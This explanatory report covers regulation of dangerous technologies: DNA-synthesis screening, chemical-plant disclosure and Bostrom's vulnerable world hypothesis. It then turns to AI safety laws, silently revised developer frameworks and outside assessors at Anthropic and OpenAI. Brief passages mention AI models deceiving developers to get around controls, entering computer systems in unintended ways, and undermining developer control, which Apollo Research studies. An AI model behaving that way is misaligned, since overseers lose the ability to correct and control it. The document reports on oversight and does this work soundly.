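But approval does not make a person trustworthy. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and an expert panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the people most likely to have passed a laboratory's checks.

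The rules for pathogen research are less settled than the rules for possessing pathogens. In May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise the policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and gave them 120 days. In July 2026 congressional researchers could not determine whether officials had finished the revision, according to Legis1.

### Mail-order DNA

Scientists have rebuilt some viruses from pieces of DNA ordered from commercial suppliers, so controlling virus samples is no longer enough. Governments have begun to regulate these suppliers because a supplier can check who a customer is and what they have ordered.

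American policy moved towards certification in stages. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to requirements attached to research funding. An April 2024 framework required federally funded life scientists to buy only from suppliers that met its conditions, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, and the White House issued one on November 5, 2026.

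The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns for universal screening, describes the new policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders and screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as a malicious customer. Machines that print DNA in the laboratory must refuse jobs that a verified system has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

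A researcher who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution, which gives universities a reason to monitor what their staff buy. In form, this is mandatory certification with a public tester. It avoids some weaknesses of private audits because suppliers do not choose who sets the test.

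The main gap is that the policy does not cover buyers without federal money, and someone planning an attack does not need a research grant. Suppliers with both public and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but those that sell only to private customers can save money by not screening. The policy is also easier to reverse than a statute, and NIST's part depends on the agency's budget.

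Congress could close the gap by passing a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, which would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene-synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market, partly because careful firms now lose business to careless ones. Large firms may also gain from rules that small ones find expensive, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists industry capture among the risks. Hopkins also expects American rules to spread abroad, since foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have begun their own efforts.

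Publishing test results could shame careless suppliers, as restaurant grades were meant to shame dirty kitchens, but it could also help malicious buyers, who need to find only one supplier that doesn't check. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want disclosures to leave these buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. They also aim to have more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. These aims are hard to combine with certification, because honest scientists have to know which suppliers are certified, and anybody can then see which are not. If every supplier had to screen, this conflict would disappear.

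### Worst-case estimates for chemical plants

A disclosure rule can create the same difficulty by accident, as happened with chemical plants. In 1990, after the Bhopal disaster, Congress required plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans. Each plan had to estimate how far the worst release might spread and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans on the internet so neighbours could press for safer plants.

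The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a national database of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. Environmental groups answered that secrecy would protect companies from their neighbours and leave plants just as vulnerable. Congress sided mostly with the FBI in 1999. Under a rule issued the next year, people who show identification can read the worst-case estimates for up to ten plants a month in federal reading rooms. They can take notes but can't make copies. Officials and emergency planners have wider access, and the restriction did not cover other parts of the plans, such as the accident histories.

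Under the restriction, a resident can still learn about the plant next door, but comparing thousands of plants takes much longer. This hinders journalists as well as potential attackers. Nobody knows whether the restriction has prevented an attack or how many safety improvements it has prevented.

Sometimes a plant can remove a hazard instead of hiding information about it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the sewage works for Washington, DC, quickly replaced its chlorine gas with a safer disinfectant. Neither its neighbours nor an attacker then had any use for information about how far a chlorine cloud might travel.

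### Could an invention make ordinary government inadequate?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme possibility: a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed), but a technology like this would be a black ball. Bostrom thinks it is mostly luck that nobody has drawn one yet, and we cannot uninvent a technology once we have it.

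His main illustration is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Real ones need scarce material and large facilities, but physicists in the 1930s had no guarantee of this. If such a weapon were easy to make, a few angry people in each country would be enough to destroy many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and at least a few people would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's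 population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

Some black balls could cause a catastrophe without any individual bent on mass murder. A technology might give an advantage to whichever country struck first, or let billions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as a worse form of climate change would. An experiment might also do harm that nobody foresaw. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force because its designers had misunderstood part of the physics. A licensing authority relying on the same experts would probably have approved the test.

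Ordinary licensing would not stop enough people from using an easily made weapon. If one person in a million would use it, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of these roughly 8,000 people worldwide would still miss eight. Bostrom therefore argues that only very effective preventive policing, together with strong global governance, could make a world with such a weapon safe. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that constantly records them, but he does not recommend building it now and admits that it could be abused.

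That abuse is the most serious objection. A government able to watch everyone could suppress all opposition, and a world government of that kind might last indefinitely. By the tests above, it would be too dangerous to set up on trust, because the harm would be irreversible and there would be no experience to learn from. Bostrom accepts the danger but thinks it might be smaller than the danger from a black ball, if one existed. The disagreement is about which danger is more probable, and neither probability has been measured.

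Another objection to Bostrom's urn metaphor is that it represents inventions as separate draws, although new defences can offset new weapons. Vaccines and better air filters, for instance, could make a released germ much less deadly. This is a good reason to develop defences faster, which Bostrom also favours. The objection is less reassuring for weapons like the nuclear bomb, against which no country has found a reliable defence in eighty years.

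Critics also doubt that mass destruction will become easy. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied state and terrorist programmes and found that money, equipment and documents often weren't enough to make a weapon, because people learned much of the skill by working together for years. Recent technology may be weakening that barrier. Legis1 notes that AI can now design DNA sequences and run laboratory experiments with little human oversight. It is uncertain how much this would help an amateur, but past failures are now a less reliable guide to future attempts.

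Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it doesn't identify which inventions could devastate civilization. A regulator who treated every new technology as a possible threat of that kind would block many beneficial ones. The hypothesis is a better reason to prepare governments to act quickly than to license any particular good.

### People who never apply

A licence directly binds only those who apply for one, and somebody planning a murder will look for another way to get the product. Strict licensing could therefore burden harmless laboratories heavily without stopping the person who worried the legislators. Handgun permits in Connecticut and Missouri do seem to have deterred some dangerous buyers, but they worked through dealers who refused to sell without a permit.

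Licensing also makes it easier to punish people who don't have a licence. If only approved laboratories may hold a dangerous germ, possession by anyone else can be a crime in itself, and police can step in before an attack. Without that rule, prosecutors must prove what the holder meant to do with the germ.

Governments ban goods that have no acceptable private use, since licensing them would be pointless. More than 180 countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or stockpile such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining. The treaty against chemical weapons does have inspectors, who confirmed in 2023 that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined.

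Controlling a scarce ingredient can work even against people who ignore the law. Making bomb-grade uranium or plutonium takes a large industrial effort, so terrorists would almost certainly have to steal or buy it. Guards, exact records and international inspections make that harder. Governments have also converted dozens of research reactors to fuel that is unsuitable for bombs, leaving fewer places to steal from. Pathogens are harder to control this way because they reproduce. A laboratory can detect missing uranium by weighing its stock, but a thief could take a trace of a living culture and grow more without the laboratory's records showing a loss.

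## How do AI laws and bills combine disclosure, certification and licensing?

Most laws on frontier models rely on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. In the European Union, companies can release a model without permission, but officials can order it off the market. China comes closest to licensing, because a company needs the regulator's clearance before it opens a chatbot to the public. The United States has no federal statute that makes developers manage catastrophic risk, only a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, and bills that Congress hasn't passed.

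| Regime | Who is covered | What they must publish or report | Who checks | Does anyone judge adequacy? | Who can stop a model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | State officials; outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Not in California or New York | Nobody in California or New York | California: up to $1 million per violation. New York: up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
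| EU AI Act | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Framework, model report and serious incidents, mostly to the regulator | European Commission; usually outside evaluators under the Code of Practice | Yes, the Commission can | The Commission, after release | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion | Test results and training-data checks, to the regulator | Provincial and national internet regulators | Yes, mainly for content | The regulator, before or after release | Suspension; fines under other laws |
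| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Model reports and incidents; frameworks from larger firms | Auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, for the largest firms | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Developers of frontier models | Whatever the Energy Department requests | Energy Department | It tests models but sets no pass mark | The law bars release by a developer that refuses to take part | At least $1 million a day |
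| White House accord | Six companies that signed | A timetable for safety controls | An internal team and a hired auditor | The auditor assesses whether controls work | The company itself | None |

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company must publish a report with each new frontier model that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and summarise their tests for catastrophic risk in each model's report. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage.

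SB 53 works a little like self-certification, except that the developer also writes the standard. Skipping a test breaks the law only if the company's framework promised it. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company in the upper tier. The law gives no official the power to block a release. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

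New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's SB 53. The amended Act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will be overseen by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

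Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is the outside audit, which lets the state discover that a developer has broken a promise without waiting for the developer or a whistleblower to report it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

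A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, including its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The public may see only summaries. Companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter.

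The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, order changes, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with worldwide turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. These powers go well beyond disclosure, because the Commission can reject a company's own judgment about what risk is acceptable. But the EU rules are weaker than the American drug law of 1938. That law gave officials 60 days to object before a new medicine went on sale, while the Code lets a company submit its model report on the day of release.

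The AI Act uses certification for a different set of products, AI systems with "high-risk" purposes such as screening job applicants. Companies will mostly certify these systems themselves, while notified bodies will check some biometric ones. The rules depend on what a system is for, so a model does not need a certificate just because it is very capable.

### China's permission before public release

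In China, measures that took effect in August 2023 require a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. Although officially called filing, this is licensing in practice, because the provider cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China accepts the filing.

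The provider first tests the service, or hires a laboratory to test it, and sends the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there run their own tests before the national regulator decides. They draw on a national standard that lists 31 risks, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

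The last requirement is unusual because it penalises too much caution in the product. The regulator's own caution is harder to measure because the regulator lists the hundreds of services it has cleared, but not those it has refused or that companies gave up on.

China's system shows that a government can review AI services before release without stopping a large industry from growing. It provides much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the standard mostly concerns what a chatbot tells its users and doesn't set a passing score for tests of whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The measures also exempt research and internal use, so a company could run a dangerous model on its own computers without filing anything. American state laws, however, already require some reporting on internal use.

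### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add outside assessment to rules similar to California's. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill's sponsors took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. More than 200 state legislators had opposed that proposal because it would have overridden many state laws, according to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the new bill.

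A developer's tier depends on its finances over the previous three years, and each tier keeps the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Size | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; report every three months on risks from internal use | Yearly compliance audit |
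| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations | Adequacy assessment at least every six months |

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk almost as California's law does, but it defines a reportable incident more broadly. The bill would count any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), while California counts a theft only if somebody is killed or hurt. Both also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

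A large developer's compliance auditor would describe any material departure from the company's framework and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor and the company could not have a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the findings. But the company would still choose its auditor, who might hope to be hired again the next year. The company could also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes.

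A compliance audit might be more useful under this bill than under California's law, because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company could not pass by promising very little. The benefit would depend on the regulations, which officials would have 180 days to write.

### A licence for the verifier

For very large developers, the independent verification organisation (IVO) would judge whether the framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. The idea comes from "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed for AI in April 2023. They argued that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for fast-changing technology, so governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these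 regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of this proposal. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would make rules that their clients had to follow, whereas an IVO would mainly assess and make recommendations. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about the recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. Rejecting the recommendations would not in itself violate the bill, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

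The FRONTIER Act would therefore license IVOs but not AI models. Before an IVO could begin work, the Commerce Department would have to approve its testing methods, staff and independence from the industry. A very large developer could lawfully release a model the day after its IVO found the safeguards inadequate, unless the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order.

King expects competition to produce good verifiers, because developers will avoid slow or incompetent ones. But developers may also avoid strict ones, as Gujarat's factories did when they chose their own pollution auditors. The bill offers some protection by letting officials order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the Gujarat experiment rechecked auditors' readings. Officials would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO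 had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

Lawsuits would add very little pressure on an IVO to be careful, because it would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that victims could trace to its wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade qualified organisations to take on the work, since no verifier could pay for a catastrophe. A careless IVO could still lose its licence and reputation, but it might keep both for years if disasters are rare.

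### Emergency orders

An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, starting only when it concluded that the risk existed, so the rule would not limit how long it took to investigate. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against a frontier developer of any size.

The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
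2. The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal, also for up to 90 days, needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer would have ten days after the provisional order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A federal court in Washington could review a final order, which would normally stay in force during the case. In all, the Secretary could halt a model for about four and a half months before having to justify the first renewal.

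By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes. Anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

The emergency power covers only imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as "present or impending." That could be hard to show for a model that might help an attacker at some unknown time. If the model's safeguards were clearly too weak but disaster did not seem close, nobody could use the power, whereas a licensing authority could refuse approval until the developer improved them. The bill would also make the emergency process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

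### Gaps and prospects

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds leave gaps in its coverage even if its checks work. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion on development and escape the adequacy assessment because it had little revenue. He would have either high revenue or high spending trigger the assessment. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

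The bill would also replace many state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the bill aims to override. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws, but could not impose their own duties to disclose catastrophic risks, hire auditors or report incidents. As drafted, this restriction has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If courts read it as the sponsors do, California's duty to publish a framework could end a year before the federal one began. Adequacy assessments would be required even later, starting a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first IVO able to do them.

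The FRONTIER Act may not become law. Six members of Congress from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees and no further action. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### Senate proposals for federal review before release

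Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over any information the department requested, which could include the models' code and weights. Developers that refused could not release their models.

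This bill is closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is, because a federal agency would test models itself and developers would have to participate before releasing them. But developers would only have to take the test, not pass it. The department would also have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, so the bill could lead to licensing later.

In December 2024, a bipartisan group led by Senator Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review developers' safeguards against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats before release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has not become law either, and has the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

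The executive branch has arranged for some review before release, but only if developers agree to it. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says developers might have to allow up to 30 days for this in their release plans. The order expressly states that it does not create any licence or permit requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The order itself would give officials no power to delay a release if they found something alarming in those 30 days.

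### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

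1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both teams and the auditor.

The controls must cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed such incidents.

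This arrangement resembles the one the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for company accounts, but it has no statute, no public body to inspect the auditors, and no specific penalty for false reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with the companies rather than regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). According to the accord, it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

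At first the accord had no deadlines. A government task force adopted its charter in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 the White House announced dates it had agreed on with all six companies. By December 31 each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

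The order of the dates is odd, because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against. The standards are also internal, so one company's could be much weaker than another's. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could narrow the differences over time.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are still voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The commitments also leave open who counts as independent, how much an auditor may see, and what happens if an audit finds serious faults. The auditors report to the company's board, which does not have to pass the findings to the government or the public. A company could meet every date on the list even if it hired a lenient auditor, gave it little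 access and kept the results to itself.

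## Have disclosure and outside assessment changed what AI developers do?

California and the European Union treat AI developers' safety frameworks as promises that outsiders can check. But each developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it, so the promises are worth less if nobody notices the changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers told readers what they had changed.

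Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with every changelog or announcement from a developer explaining a revision. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven developers, and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment was any statement that the developer would or might do something. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firm it was, what the developer would disclose or what had to follow from a result.

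For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned of it. Suppose a developer halves the number of biological-weapons tests it promises to run. If it announces that it will test less often, it has identified the change. If it announces only that it has updated its testing schedule, readers know where to look but not what changed. If it doesn't mention testing, the change is silent. The strict measure counts the vague announcement and the silent change as failures, while the lenient measure counts only the silent change.

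Developers had published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts identified 140 of the changes, referred vaguely to 134 and omitted 118. The strict measure counts both vague references and omissions as failures, which puts the share of unidentified changes at 64 per cent (252 of 392). The lenient measure counts only omissions, which puts it at 30 per cent (118 of 392). Both figures exclude xAI, which published no account of its four revisions. The strict figure depends on whether one counts commitments or sections. If a changelog is vague about a section in which three commitments changed, that counts as three failures. When Zhu counted sections instead, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent.

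### Which promises did developers loosen?

Across all twelve revisions, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added 173 commitments, and additions and strengthenings together slightly outnumbered weakenings. These counts don't measure whether the frameworks became stricter overall, because losing one firm threshold can matter more than gaining ten procedures.

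Developers announced the weakenings less often than the strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer that anybody meant to hide them. The people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

Some of the unannounced changes look important. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, and gave double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version dropped the number and compared the pace only with "historical rates", while the announcement described the levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its policy left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of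 the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

Anthropic has usually gone further than its competitors by publishing a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu checked one redline and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries omitted. But Anthropic published no redline for its largest revision, which made 86 material changes. Anthropic's explanation of that revision left 58 of them unidentified on the strict measure, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

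The study's main weakness is that only one person judged the documents. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu, who wrote the coding rules and whose hypothesis the study tested, settled the doubtful cases. Claude models, mostly the same one, also did the reliability checks. Their codings agreed closely on which changes were material, but less closely on whether a loosely worded announcement had identified a change. The lenient figure of 30 per cent is therefore more dependable than the strict one. Claude also judged its own maker's documents, though Anthropic's results were close to the average.

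California's SB 53 does not seem to have made revisions easier to follow. Developers left 60 per cent of changes unidentified in the three revisions they finished before the law took effect, and 67 per cent in the five they finished afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Its wording may be part of the problem, because developers must justify a modification but can do so in general terms. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, which developers can also write in general terms. Zhu would make developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Otherwise, an auditor who checks a company against its current framework will not learn of promises the company has dropped.

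### How much did the frameworks promise?

Even an unchanged framework may commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could have promised much more by copying what others had already promised.

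The frameworks were weakest where they would have restricted what a company could do. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development.

Part of the gap exists because nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their methods and AI developers only a few years. Stelling and colleagues also scored what the companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Several developers have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are out of date.

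Vague promises also make SB 53 harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear when a developer has violated its own framework. If a framework says the company will pause development "as appropriate" and the company never pauses, California's attorney general would struggle to prove that it had violated the framework.

Disclosure about AI models in general has not improved steadily either. Zhu cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they reveal about their models, as evidence that transparency rose at first and then declined. The companies knew researchers were scoring them, so public comparison alone has not been enough to keep disclosure increasing.

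### What did outsiders find at Anthropic?

Outside reviewers have had more visible effects on companies' claims. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating AI research. METR then updated its review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The first review may have prompted the revision, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

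The next report, from August 2026, shows more clearly what an outsider can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

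METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company has an interest in judging that its models are still below a threshold it set. Someone who read only the public Risk Report would not have known how close the judgment was.

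Readers still have to take much of METR's work on trust. For a longer assessment, its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed employees about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible worry about research methods, but a company could raise it about almost any inconvenient detail.

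### On what terms did Anthropic and OpenAI let assessors in?

Assessors used to test a finished model shortly before its release. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company. Anthropic promises METR "employee-like" access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

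OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access, but the programme that followed appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is one of four organisations that OpenAI chose as assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Another assessor, Apollo Research, studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers. It is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

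| Assessor | Access | Question | What the company can keep out of the report | What the assessor may still say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Like an employee's | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted evidence, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed areas of training, testing and internal use | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |
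| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests and records | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce will test at least one internal model but is banned from publishing the results. This is the most serious limit on its work, because internal models are often a developer's most capable. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act but belongs to the same organisation.

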